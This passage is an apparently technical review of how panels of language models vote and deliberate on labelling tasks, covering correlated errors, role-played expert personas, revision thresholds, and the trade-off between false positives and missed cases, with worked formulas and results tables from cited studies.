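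| How the panel's threshold was set | Average loss (×100) |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Chosen for the costs, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| Chosen for the costs, allowing for correlation | 50.77 |

About four fifths of the improvement came from fitting the threshold to how serious each of the two errors is. Allowing for correlation added less, although it changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases. Both methods need labelled items from the same kind of task, since the designer has to know how often members err.

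### What a vote cannot recover

A vote counts labels without considering the reasons for them, so it cannot recover a correct label that is outvoted. On a set of difficult general-knowledge questions, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that single samples from 13 open models were right 52.4% of the time on average, while at least one of 30 samples was right on 67.7% of questions. Across their question-answering tests, voting achieved almost none of the possible improvement. Some of the extra right answers would have been lucky guesses, which a careful reader might not be able to identify.

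Comparing the members' reasoning can correct some errors that a majority vote cannot. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a separate auditor model find the points where the members' reasoning diverged and decide which branch had better support. On mathematics problems where the majority was wrong and a minority was right, the auditor chose the right answer 65% of the time on one test and 82% on another. A majority vote scores 0% on such problems by definition. Across all items in four tests, the auditor's average gain over voting was only about three percentage points, partly because these problems make up a limited share of any test. Mathematics also suits this method, since an auditor can check a calculation more easily than a judgment about what an email implies.

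### Discussion that only counts answers

Choi and colleagues analysed a discussion in which members respond only to how many of them gave each answer. In their model, each member has a weight for every possible label and chooses each label with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, every member adds the number of members who chose each label, itself included, to its own weight for that label.

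Suppose the email is negative, and three members each start with a weight of 8 on leaving it unflagged and 2 on flagging it, so each is right with probability 0.8. On average, 2.4 of the three choose the right label, which raises the expected weight on that label to 8 + 2.4 = 10.4 out of a new total of 13, again a probability of 0.8.

In any one discussion, the probability rises to 11/13, or 85%, if all three members are right, and falls to 9/13, or 69%, if only one is. Over many discussions, the rises and falls cancel out, however many rounds the members hold. The probability is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present one.

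A vote after discussion can be less accurate than a vote before it, even though each member's expected accuracy stays the same. In the example, the first-round majority is right 89.6% of the time. After one round of discussion, a new vote is right 89.1% of the time, because the members have all been influenced by the same answers, including any wrong ones, and their errors have become correlated. If the members start with weights of only 0.8 and 0.2, so that a few answers sway them easily, the new vote is right only 85.1% of the time, and about half of the gain from voting is lost.

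The theorem requires each member's belief in the right label to match the average belief of the members whose answers it reads. This holds if all members start identical and everyone sees every answer, but it can fail if they see only their neighbours in a line or ring. If members differ, a weak one can improve by copying stronger ones while the strong ones get worse. Choi and colleagues show that the panel's pooled belief still doesn't change on average if every member sees everyone and gives its starting beliefs the same total weight.

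For a panel of experts, the theorem's most important assumption is that only the count of answers influences the experts. The linguist's reason for not flagging the email would influence the others no more than a bare "no". Right and wrong answers each add one to a weight, so right answers have no advantage. Under the theorem's other assumptions, discussion can raise average accuracy only if right answers, or the reasons behind them, are more persuasive than wrong ones.

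In Choi and colleagues' own experiments, the members' average accuracy stayed nearly flat over five rounds on most tests, close to the theorem's prediction. The clearest exception was formal logic, where the accuracy of copies of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 49% to 40%. This suggests that wrong answers persuaded more members than right ones did, though the test had only 126 questions. A flat average is also weak support for the theorem, because it would appear if the members never changed their answers.

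### Members that read the same evidence

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, examined discussion in terms of information. Suppose every member reads the same email and the same definition. Whatever they write to one another depends on those texts and on random choices of words, and the random choices have nothing to do with the correct label. The messages therefore cannot add any evidence about the label. In symbols:

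I(Y; messages | shared text) = 0

Y is the correct label, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An ideal reader who had drawn every possible conclusion from the email and the definition would learn nothing more from the discussion.

Language models can miss things that an ideal reader would notice. In the invented example, the governance specialist didn't notice that the email contained no claim about a project until the linguist pointed it out. Recognising a good reason can take less work than finding one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also allows that a model with limited computation may improve by thinking longer, drawing more samples or discussing the item. The theorem doesn't predict which of these works best for the same number of tokens.

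Messages can carry new evidence if members start with different material. For example, one member might have the earlier emails in the thread and another the text of Apache's rules. Assigning a member a role in the prompt may change how it reads the email, but doesn't give it any new documents. Members built on different models are an intermediate case, since one may have learned a fact about release rules that another lacks.

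For discussion to correct an error, members who hold different evidence have to share it and use it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each of five copies of Llama 3.1 8B some shared and some private evidence about which of four candidates to choose. The shared evidence favoured a wrong candidate. All five copies mentioned all of their private evidence in only 6% of cases, and the panel chose the right candidate 18% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. A single copy that saw all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. The model was small and the task artificial, but the result shows that a panel can fail to use much of its evidence when that evidence is divided among its members.

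### When a round of revision lowers accuracy

Another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's results concerns the revisions themselves. Let p be the members' average accuracy before a round. Suppose each wrong member becomes right with probability a, and each right member becomes wrong with probability b. The round adds a(1 − p) through corrective revisions and takes away bp through harmful ones:

change in accuracy = a(1 − p) − bp

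The change is negative whenever p is greater than a / (a + b).

If a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a wrong member is twice as likely to change as a right one, and the threshold is 0.2 / 0.3, or 67%. Members that start at 80% accuracy would then gain 0.2 × 20 = 4 points from corrective revisions and lose 0.1 × 80 = 8 from harmful ones, so their accuracy would fall to 76%. They have four times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to correct, so to break even, wrong members would have to change four times as readily as right ones. At 90%, they would have to change nine times as readily.

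If the rates stay the same, further rounds lower accuracy towards the 67% threshold, to 73% after the second round and 71% after the third. A panel that started at 50% would rise towards the threshold. Discussion at these rates would therefore help members whose accuracy starts below 67% and harm those who start above it.

A check from outside the discussion can change the result. Suppose a program checks that every passage a member quotes appears in the email, and this blocks 80% of harmful revisions but only 10% of corrective ones. Then a is 0.18 and b is 0.02, the threshold rises to 90%, and members that start at 80% accuracy gain 2 percentage points instead of losing 4.

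### Fewer false positives, more misses

Negatives and positives need separate calculations, because withdrawing a flag corrects an error on a negative but creates one on a positive. Suppose members withdraw 50% of their wrong flags and 15% of their right ones during a round. They also add flags to 1% of the negatives they had passed and 10% of the positives they had missed.

On negatives, a is 0.5 and b is 0.01, which gives a threshold of 98%. The members start with 90% of negatives right, so the round helps. On positives, a is 0.1 and b is 0.15, which gives a threshold of 40%. They start at 80%, so the round does harm. For a typical member labelling the 1,000 items in the example, the expected results are:

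| | Before the round | After the round |
|---|---|---|
| False flags | 90 | 53 |
| Positives found | 80 | 70 |
| Positives missed | 20 | 30 |
| Precision | 47% | 57% |
| Accuracy | 89% | 92% |

Precision and accuracy both rise, but the number of missed cases grows by half. A study that reported only precision and accuracy would make the discussion look like an improvement with no drawback.

False positives can fall even if the members can't tell correct flags from wrong ones. If they withdrew 30% of all flags at random, the false-positive rate would drop from 10% to 7% and recall from 80% to 56%, while precision would stay at 47%. When members add no new flags, precision improves only if they withdraw a larger share of the wrong flags than of the correct ones.

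### When members follow the majority

The threshold assumes that a and b stay constant however many colleagues agree with a member, which can be far from true. Suppose three members always switch to the majority's label, whatever reasons are given. If each is independently right 80% of the time, a wrong member has a 64% chance of facing two right colleagues, so a = 0.64, and a right member has a 4% chance of facing two wrong ones, so b = 0.04. On harder items, where each is right only 40% of the time, the same rule gives a = 0.16 and b = 0.36. Revision rates measured on easy items would therefore be badly misleading for hard ones.

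In this case the panel's label never changes, because only outvoted members switch. Individual accuracy on the easier items still rises from 80% to 89.6%, which could look like successful deliberation. Discussion improves on the first-round vote only if a minority, or a member that finds a new reason, persuades enough of the others to change the result.

In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with divided evidence, agreement seemed to keep copies from changing their answers. When all five copies had named the same wrong candidate, a copy abandoned it only 4.4% of the time after reading the others' messages, compared with 63% when the messages came from unrelated cases. Some of those changes may have been random, since the unrelated messages used the same candidates' names. A copy that abandoned one wrong candidate could also choose another wrong one.

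## Do role-played experts differ from one another, and do they judge like real experts?

Designers use role prompts to make copies of one model read the same item differently. To test the prompts, a researcher needs items that real experts labelled separately and then discussed, so that simulated experts can follow the same two steps.

### Simulating two known experts

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses such a set from a tutoring project. Two experts independently sorted 825 tutor remarks into categories such as giving a hint or prompting a correction, then agreed on a consensus label for each. Their first labels differed on 336 remarks (41%).

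The researchers first tried to replay the discussion of those 336 remarks. They gave each of two copies of GPT-4o one expert's original labels and let the copies debate for up to ten rounds. In one version, each copy also received a persona extracted from that expert's doctoral thesis. The debates ended on the experts' consensus label for 47.6% of the remarks with personas and 52.1% without. Debates that never reached agreement, 36 with personas and 38 without, counted as wrong.

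The gap amounts to about 15 remarks, which could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the personas did harm. But both scores are poor. If the experts always settled on one of their two original labels, a coin toss would find the right one half the time. (It would do somewhat worse if they sometimes chose a third.)

In a second test, GPT-4o labelled all 825 remarks under each persona without starting from the experts' labels, as a working panel would have to. It matched the consensus on 40.2% of remarks under one persona and 41.3% under the other. The two personas disagreed on 110 remarks and settled 100 of these through debate, but the outcome was right for only 21.8% of the 110. Over all 825 remarks, the panel scored 41.3%, no higher than the better persona alone.

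Debate could not correct most of the errors, because they were on remarks the simulated experts agreed about. The real experts had disagreed on 41% of the remarks, but the simulated experts disagreed on only 110 (13%). They gave the same label to each of the other 715, and the reported percentages imply that about 400 of those labels were wrong. Even if debate had settled all 110 disputed remarks correctly, the panel's accuracy would have been only about 52%.

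### Changing the persona or changing the model

He and colleagues then asked whether a different model would add more variety than a different persona. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each labelled the 825 remarks three times: as the first expert, as the second, and with no persona. The researchers compared the twelve sets of labels using kappa, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, whose formula is:

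kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two annotators who each flag 10% of emails at random will agree on 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% of them. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

Agreement was higher when one model played different experts (kappa of about 0.68 to 0.90) than when different models played the same expert (about 0.48 to 0.64). Kappa doesn't measure accuracy, so the greater variety between models may not have brought their judgments closer to those of the real experts.

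The evidence comes from one annotation project with two experts, and only GPT-4o took part in the debates. A stronger model might discuss the remarks better, and a doctoral thesis may not reveal much about how its author labels a tutor's remark. Still, he and his colleagues acted on this evidence in their main study, where they used several models without personas and sent the cases on which the models disagreed to the human experts.

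*SynthAVE* supports the same conclusion. Its 21 judges, each a model paired with a prompt, checked labels for online products. Errors correlated at 0.53 between two judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between two from different families, so changing the prompt added less independent information than changing the model family.

### What a persona does change

Personas affect what a model writes. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) simulated social networks in which each account ran on one of five open models. Each account also had a persona taken from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They could identify an account's persona from word choice and similar features alone 33% of the time, about 14 times the rate expected from guessing. They could identify its model 92% of the time, but this was a much easier task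 because there were only five models and dozens of personas.

The number of comments each account received allows a fairer comparison. In networks with two models, the model explained 10.2% of the variation in comments per post and the persona explained 8.6%. In networks with four models, the model explained 31.7% and the persona 5.6%. However, comment counts measure popularity rather than judgment, and a persona could change an account's style without changing how it would label an email.

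In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six open models answer a political questionnaire under 200,000 invented personas, then picked 400 personas per model from the political extremes. The models then used these personas to judge whether posts were hateful. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B on 10,000 posts. Its accuracy with no persona was 78.0%.

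| Persona | Posts flagged | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian right | 31.5% | 51.1% | 73.8% | 78.9% |
| Authoritarian left | 34.7% | 49.8% | 79.2% | 78.1% |
| Libertarian right | 35.2% | 50.0% | 80.9% | 78.2% |
| Libertarian left | 36.7% | 49.5% | 83.5% | 77.9% |

Accuracy hardly differs between the political personas, but recall differs by almost ten points. The libertarian-left personas caught about 200 more hateful posts than the authoritarian-right personas, but also wrongly flagged about 300 more harmless ones. So on general hate speech, a political persona mostly changes how readily the model flags a post as hateful.

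The personas differed more on posts attacking political groups than on general posts. Civelli and colleagues used 688 posts attacking political groups, all of which human annotators had labelled hateful. Llama-3.1-70B flagged 69.6% of the attacks on liberals under left-wing personas and 51.0% under right-wing ones. It flagged 63.1% of the attacks on right-wingers under left-wing personas and 75.9% under right-wing ones. Average kappa between personas from different political quadrants was 0.41 on these posts, compared with 0.84 on the general ones.

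Role prompts can therefore produce real disagreement where the label depends on political sympathies. A panel with personas from both sides might catch a one-sided judgment that a single persona would miss. However, these personas were deliberately extreme, and they differ in whom they protect. Expert personas, such as a linguist and a governance specialist, are supposed to bring different knowledge.

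Simulated members who start with very different views do not necessarily discuss a question as people would. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) compared simulated groups with human assemblies debating public policy. In a pilot with two models and three topics, personas raised the diversity of starting views from about 7.5 to 27.7 on the study's scale, compared with about 18.8 for the human groups. During discussion, agreement in the human groups rose by 0.077 on the considerations behind the decision and by 0.104 on which policy they preferred. In the persona groups, agreement rose by 0.066 on considerations, but the change on preferences (−0.008) was indistinguishable from zero. The pilot was small, and its human participants were debating policy, not labelling items as experts.

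### The persona tax

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested whether more varied personas make a panel more accurate. They used 23 open models with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. In the basic panel, three copies of a model answered a question, answered again in two further rounds after reading one another's answers, and then took a majority vote. Since the panel produces nine answers, the fair comparison is a majority vote over nine separate samples from the same model. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on 100 questions per task.

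| Task | One answer | Panel, no personas | Panel, most diverse personas | Nine votes, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.0 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 88.5 | 91.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 75.2 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 73.9 | 80.6 |
| Average | 80.4 | 84.4 | 81.9 | 84.8 |

The plain panel beat a single answer by 4 points, but nine votes did at least as well. The panel generated about as much text as the nine votes but processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because its members kept rereading one another's answers. Giving the members personas reduced the panel's 4-point lead by 2.5 points.

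The researchers also had the models write short biographies of computer scientists and measured the share of checkable claims that were correct. A single biography scored 54.6%, the plain panel 55.6% and the persona panel 51.8%. Nine biographies written separately scored 64.6% when pooled.

One explanation for the loss is that the personas were too different to understand one another. One of the 50, for example, was a Zen master who speaks in short, paradoxical riddles. To test this explanation, Ferreira and colleagues varied how similar the personas on each team were. They used the model's own internal representation to convert each persona's description into a vector (a list of numbers), then scored each trio's diversity by the determinant of the matrix of similarities between its vectors. For two personas with similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c², which is 0 if the vectors point the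 same way and 1 if they are at right angles. For each model, they ranked every possible trio and tested eleven, from the most alike to the most diverse.

The most similar trios did worst, scoring 4.3 points lower than panels without personas on GSM8K, 4.2 lower on MMLU and 7.3 lower on CommonsenseQA. As the trios became more diverse, accuracy stayed level or rose slightly, with a gain of 2.9 points on MMLU. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the loss comes from having a persona at all, and call it a persona tax. They suggest that keeping up a role takes capacity that a small model needs for the question. In support of this, the loss was smaller in more capable models, and the length of the description explained little of it.

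The diverse trios also disagreed no more often in their first-round answers than the similar ones. This matters more for a panel than the tax does, because a vote can only use differences that show up in the answers. Varying the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, didn't help either, changing the accuracy of majority votes by less than half a point on average.

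These results don't rule out useful expert roles. The personas were odd styles of reasoning, not specialists in the subject of the question, and none of the tasks asked whether an item met a definition. The largest model, Llama-4-Scout, was also an exception, as its most diverse persona panels beat its own sampled votes by 87% to 83% on MMLU and by 91% to 89% on CommonsenseQA. Each test had only 100 questions, so those margins are four questions and two questions.

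### Panels of different models

Ferreira and colleagues also built 80 teams of three different models. After three rounds of discussion, these teams averaged 88.4%, while a vote over nine separate answers from the same three models averaged 89.4%. The difference was small but appeared again on a second set of questions. In teams with only two different models, discussion scored 1.6 to 2.7 points lower than the vote. Five-member teams with four different models did about as well as a vote over fifteen answers.

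Discussion corrected some errors. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for panels built on one model. Across the study, members made corrective revisions in 7.6% of cases and harmful ones in 4.0%. In a test with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% in the first round to 87.2% in the second, then stayed flat through the fifth. But extra votes from the same models produced at least as large a gain without discussion.

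A team's accuracy depended mainly on how strong its members were. Teams of three strong models averaged 93.7%, teams of three middling ones 87.0% and teams of three weak ones 75.6%. Variety also helped some weaker teams on knowledge questions. In 19 cases, a team of weak or middling models beat its best member by at least 10 points after discussion. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points with discussion and 16.4 with voting alone.

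In long discussions, the transcript became too long for some models to process, and they returned empty answers, which were counted as wrong. In one comparison, panels trailed sampled votes by 1.8 points before the researchers fixed the problem and by less than 0.1 afterwards. Earlier experiments with long transcripts may have had the same problem without anyone noticing.

### How often different models make the same mistake

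Different models vary more than different personas do, but they still share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took every pair of models on two public leaderboards and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options, they did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

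More accurate models shared more of their errors. On the first leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors about 13 points more often. Sharing a company added only 2 points. On the second, the accuracy effect was about 5 points, and sharing a company or a basic architecture added 7 to 8 points each. The questions may explain part of the accuracy effect, because a strong model's few remaining errors probably fall on questions with a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key, where other strong models would go wrong in the same way.

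In a task closer to a panel's work, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The models' deviations from the human rating correlated at about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. This correlation somewhat overstates the models' shared error, because a mistaken human rating makes both models look wrong in the same direction.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found a similar pattern when they told 15 models to each answer 305 multiple-choice questions as an expert in Colombian law. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. This figure covers all the models that got a question wrong, while Kim and colleagues' 60% is for pairs, so the two aren't directly comparable.

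A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote lost partly because models shared errors and partly because the weakest model, at 57.7%, counted as much as the best. The vote was still much more accurate than the average model, at about 75%, and beat 11 of the 15. A user without an answer key might not know which four models to prefer to the vote.

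### Errors on the same items

With yes-or-no labels, two panel members who are both wrong always agree, so counting matching wrong answers doesn't help. The correlation of their errors and the effective number of votes both capture whether members are wrong on the same items, which is what matters here.

In Kohli's test, the nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. If the models had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine gave the same label, they were wrong on 9.1% of items.

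Rewording the prompt barely changed the correlation, but asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Kohli did not test personas. For comparison, ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three datasets. That estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, so it misses any habits that particular annotators share.

Larger panels of models did not have many more effective votes. On the same kind of task, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* estimated that 32 models had 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. Replacing some of the six most accurate models with ones ranked 15th or lower made the panel more accurate and more independent, because the strong models had largely duplicated one another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a higher figure, 3.51, for ten open models that chose the better of two answers. In *RoPoLL* (2026),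 the average correlation between 13 judges was 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third. These correlations would limit a panel of any size to about 2.0 effective votes on the first two datasets and 1.4 on the third.

In Kohli's panel, models from different companies were only slightly less correlated than models from the same company. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. The gap was wider in *SynthAVE*, so the benefit of mixing companies seems to depend on the task and on which models are in the panel.

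Models of different designs can also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with two classifiers that return only a probability for each permitted answer. It examined the 84 ratings that one classifier, Jev, got wrong with the most confidence. On these, three recent language models gave the same wrong rating in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the second classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of these may not be clear errors, because most of Jev's were on items where the human raters disagreed.

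### When two members accept the same false claim

For false positives, the most direct measure is how often two members both accept something untrue. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split this rate into two parts. If the members' false-positive rates are p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation r, then:

joint false-positive rate = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

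The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared errors. Suppose two members each wrongly flag 10% of negatives. If r is 0.36, both flag 0.01 + 0.36 × 0.09 = 4.2% of them. If r falls to 0.26, this overlap falls to 3.3%. Lowering each member's own false-positive rate from 10% to 8%, with r still at 0.36, would also reduce the overlap to 3.3%.

Those two correlations come from Gorbett and colleagues' tests of 15 open models. They used a probe, a simple classifier, to read each model's verdict from its internal activations, and found average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second type of probe, it was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% for individual pairs, so the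 choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from different families.

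## Does deliberation reduce false positives, and at what cost in missed cases?

Deliberation reduces false positives in some labelling tasks, but the panel usually misses more real cases. In other tasks, the panel flags more items than a single model and produces more false positives. A few panels have made fewer errors of both kinds. Comparing these results requires knowing whether a panel got better at distinguishing real cases from other items or only flagged more or fewer items.

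### Better judgment or a different threshold?

A classifier can be treated as giving each item a score and flagging those above a threshold. A panel improves on a single model's judgment only if it does better than that model could with a different threshold.

A measure from signal detection theory, d′ ("d-prime"), stays the same when only the threshold moves:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(recall) − Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate)

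Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If the scores of positives and negatives follow normal curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. Guessing gives a d′ of 0.

The classifier in the running example has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, so its d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. The table shows the results it would give at other thresholds on 1,000 items, of which 100 are truly positive.

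| False-positive rate | Recall | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| 10% | 80% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 5% | 68% | 68 | 45 | 60% |
| 2% | 53% | 53 | 18 | 75% |

A panel that halved the false flags to 45 would therefore have to find more than 68 of the positives to outperform a stricter single model. If it found only 60, the stricter model would be better, even though the panel's precision had risen from 47% to 57%.

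Real scores may not follow normal curves, so small differences in d′ mean little. None of the studies below reports d′, but most give enough detail to calculate it.

### A critic that overturns too much

When US agencies release documents under freedom-of-information law, they can withhold deliberative passages, which contain the opinions and recommendations that officials exchange before a decision. Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, had two models look for such sentences in documents and emails from the Clinton White House. Annotators had labelled 1,291 of the 4,502 sentences as deliberative. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 9B, an open model small enough to run on an agency's own hardware.

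Larooij and Graus tried two designs with three model calls. In the first, a second call receives the sentence and the first call's label before giving its own, and a third call breaks any tie. In the second, a critic looks for flaws in the first call's reasoning, and if the critic disagrees with the label, a judge decides. Later calls always receive the earlier answers, so neither design is a panel of independent experts.

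The table gives the results for Qwen3.5 9B. The step-by-step prompt explains the exemption and asks the model to check each condition in turn. The examples are five sentences the model had got wrong.

| Method | Precision | Recall | False flags | Misses | MCC | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 70.8% | 45.8% | 244 | 700 | 0.444 | 1.33 |
| Short prompt, second opinion and tie-break | 76.9% | 40.0% | 155 | 775 | 0.446 | 1.41 |
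| Step-by-step prompt | 54.2% | 74.6% | 814 | 328 | 0.455 | 1.33 |
| Step-by-step prompt, critic and judge | 53.9% | 47.7% | 527 | 675 | 0.326 | 0.92 |
| Step-by-step prompt with examples | 54.2% | 80.0% | 873 | 258 | 0.484 | 1.45 |
| The same, with critic and judge | 56.1% | 45.6% | 461 | 702 | 0.334 | 0.95 |

MCC stands for the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between the model's labels and the reference labels. It is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels no better than chance. With TP and FP for true and false flags, and TN and FN for items correctly and wrongly left unflagged, the formula is:

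MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The second opinion and tie-break removed about 89 false flags and added about 75 misses. The MCC hardly changed and d′ rose only slightly, so most of the fall in false positives came from flagging less often. The panel made the results worse if, as Larooij and Graus argue, failing to redact a sensitive sentence does more harm than redacting too much.

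Changing the prompt for a single call is enough to move the operating point, without a panel. The step-by-step prompt produced 1,777 flags and the short prompt 835, but d′ was 1.33 with both. An agency that wanted fewer flags could use the short prompt.

The critic and judge did worse than a stricter threshold would have. With the best single-call prompt, they cut recall from 80.0% to 45.6% and raised precision by only two percentage points.

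Larooij and Graus examined 1,538 sentences on which the judge sided with the critic against the first label. The changes removed 611 false flags and added 129 correct ones, but also removed 476 correct flags and added 322 false ones, so only 48% of the changes corrected an error. These totals match the difference between the two step-by-step rows without examples, so they show where that panel went wrong. It withdrew 75% of the false flags and 49% of the correct ones. These withdrawals alone would have raised precision from 54% to 71%, but the new false flags cancelled the gain.

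The panels did much less harm with Gemini. Adding a second opinion and tie-break to the short prompt removed about 54 false flags but added about 27 misses, which left the MCC almost unchanged (0.502 to 0.501). Adding a critic and judge to the step-by-step prompt raised the MCC slightly, from 0.432 to 0.449. But none of Gemini's three panel versions had a higher MCC than the short prompt used once.

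### When a member gives up the right label

A panel can lose a correct answer in discussion even when its members first label each item separately. Chen, Tauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries*, tested this on recordings by people with persecutory thoughts. In 63 of the 122 test transcripts, the reference labels marked at least one delusional belief. Two open models, GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS, labelled each transcript separately. They disagreed in 31 transcripts about whether there was a delusion or which type it was. They debated these transcripts for up to two turns, and a third model, Qwen-3, made the final decision.

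In one transcript, the speaker felt that people were looking them up online to find things to use against them, but also called such thoughts irrational. The reference label was persecutory delusion, which GPT-OSS gave at first. GLM-4.6 argued that someone who doubts a belief does not hold it with fixed conviction. GPT-OSS agreed within one turn, and Qwen-3 also found no delusion in the passage.

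Chen and colleagues report only F1 scores for the debate, but these scores and the number of transcripts each model flagged imply the following counts for the task of deciding whether a transcript contained any delusion.

| Method | Found, out of 63 | Wrongly flagged, out of 59 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS alone | 62 | 17 |
| GLM-4.6 alone | 57 | 13 |
| Qwen-3 alone | 52 | 9 |
| Majority vote of the three | 58 | 12 |
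| Qwen-3 decides, no debate | 58 | 13 |
| Debate, then Qwen-3 decides | 53 | 11 |

The debate produced six fewer false positives than GPT-OSS alone but missed nine more real cases. A majority vote among the same three models found five more real cases than the debate, with only one more false positive.

The reference labels in this task are uncertain, because the two clinical psychologists agreed on whether a delusion was present in only 62% of transcripts before a third person resolved their disagreements. GLM-4.6's argument about doubt also had some basis, since the usual definition of a delusion requires strong conviction. But the prompt contained the annotation guidelines, and GPT-OSS had applied them as the human annotators did until GLM-4.6 objected.

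### Panels that flag more

Some panels are built to find problems that a single reader would overlook. *Let the Trial Begin* (Widyasari, Ang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such panel, VulTrial, which is modelled on a court. A "security researcher" lists possible weaknesses in a piece of code, and the "code author" responds to each one. A moderator summarises both sides, and a review board gives the verdict. The panel flags the code only if the board finds at least one weakness that is valid, severe and in need of an immediate fix.

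The test used 435 pairs of similar functions, one vulnerable and one safe. With GPT-4o, a single model labelled both functions correctly in 9.2% of pairs, and VulTrial did so in 18.6%. This doubling is weak evidence of better judgment, because tossing a coin for each function would get both labels right in 25% of pairs.

Most of the improvement in the headline score came from the panel flagging more often. Recall rose from 19% to 60%, but the false-positive rate also rose, from 17% to 53%. Precision barely changed, from 54% to 53%, on a test where random flagging would score 50%. The panel did discriminate slightly better than the single model. It got 18.6% of pairs right and 11.5% exactly the wrong way round, a gap of 7.1 points, compared with 2.5 for the single model.

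Widyasari and colleagues also showed how much one role can change that readiness by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 50 pairs of functions, for one role at a time. The code author initially accepted about two alleged vulnerabilities for each one it rejected, but after it was tuned, it rejected about four for each one it accepted. VulTrial's recall then fell to 21% and its false-positive rate to 16%, close to the single model's rates. Tuning the moderator instead left recall at 57% and lowered the false-positive rate to 47%, so VulTrial distinguished vulnerable from safe functions slightly better.

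### Finding more and then pruning

A panel can also collect every member's flags and use discussion to remove the mistaken ones. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) used this approach to find faulty steps in solutions to advanced mathematics problems. Their main test, Hard2Verify, has 200 solutions with about 1,860 steps in total, of which about 780 are faulty.

Each panel member first lists faults alone. A moderator who cannot see the problem or the solution then decides who speaks next and what they should address. The panel accepts a fault if a majority endorses it, or if one member raises it and nobody contests it. Treating silence as agreement favours recall.

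Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, averaged 85% precision and 54% recall when working alone. After discussion, the panel had 81% precision and 79% recall. It made more false flags than a typical member but found many more faults. It was also better at telling faulty cases from sound ones, with d′ rising from 1.59 to 1.89.

Most of this gain came without discussion. Flagging every step that any of the three copies had flagged (the union) gave 81% precision and 74% recall. Discussion added 4.5 points of recall at the same precision.

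In the other panels, discussion mainly removed false flags from the union. The table shows approximate counts for three of these panels, calculated from the published rates.

| Panel | False flags removed by discussion | True flags lost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and four other large models | 68 of 264 | 10 of 690 |
| Five small and medium open models | 47 of 213 | 9 of 612 |
| Three copies of Qwen3.6-27B | 37 of 135 | 23 of 494 |

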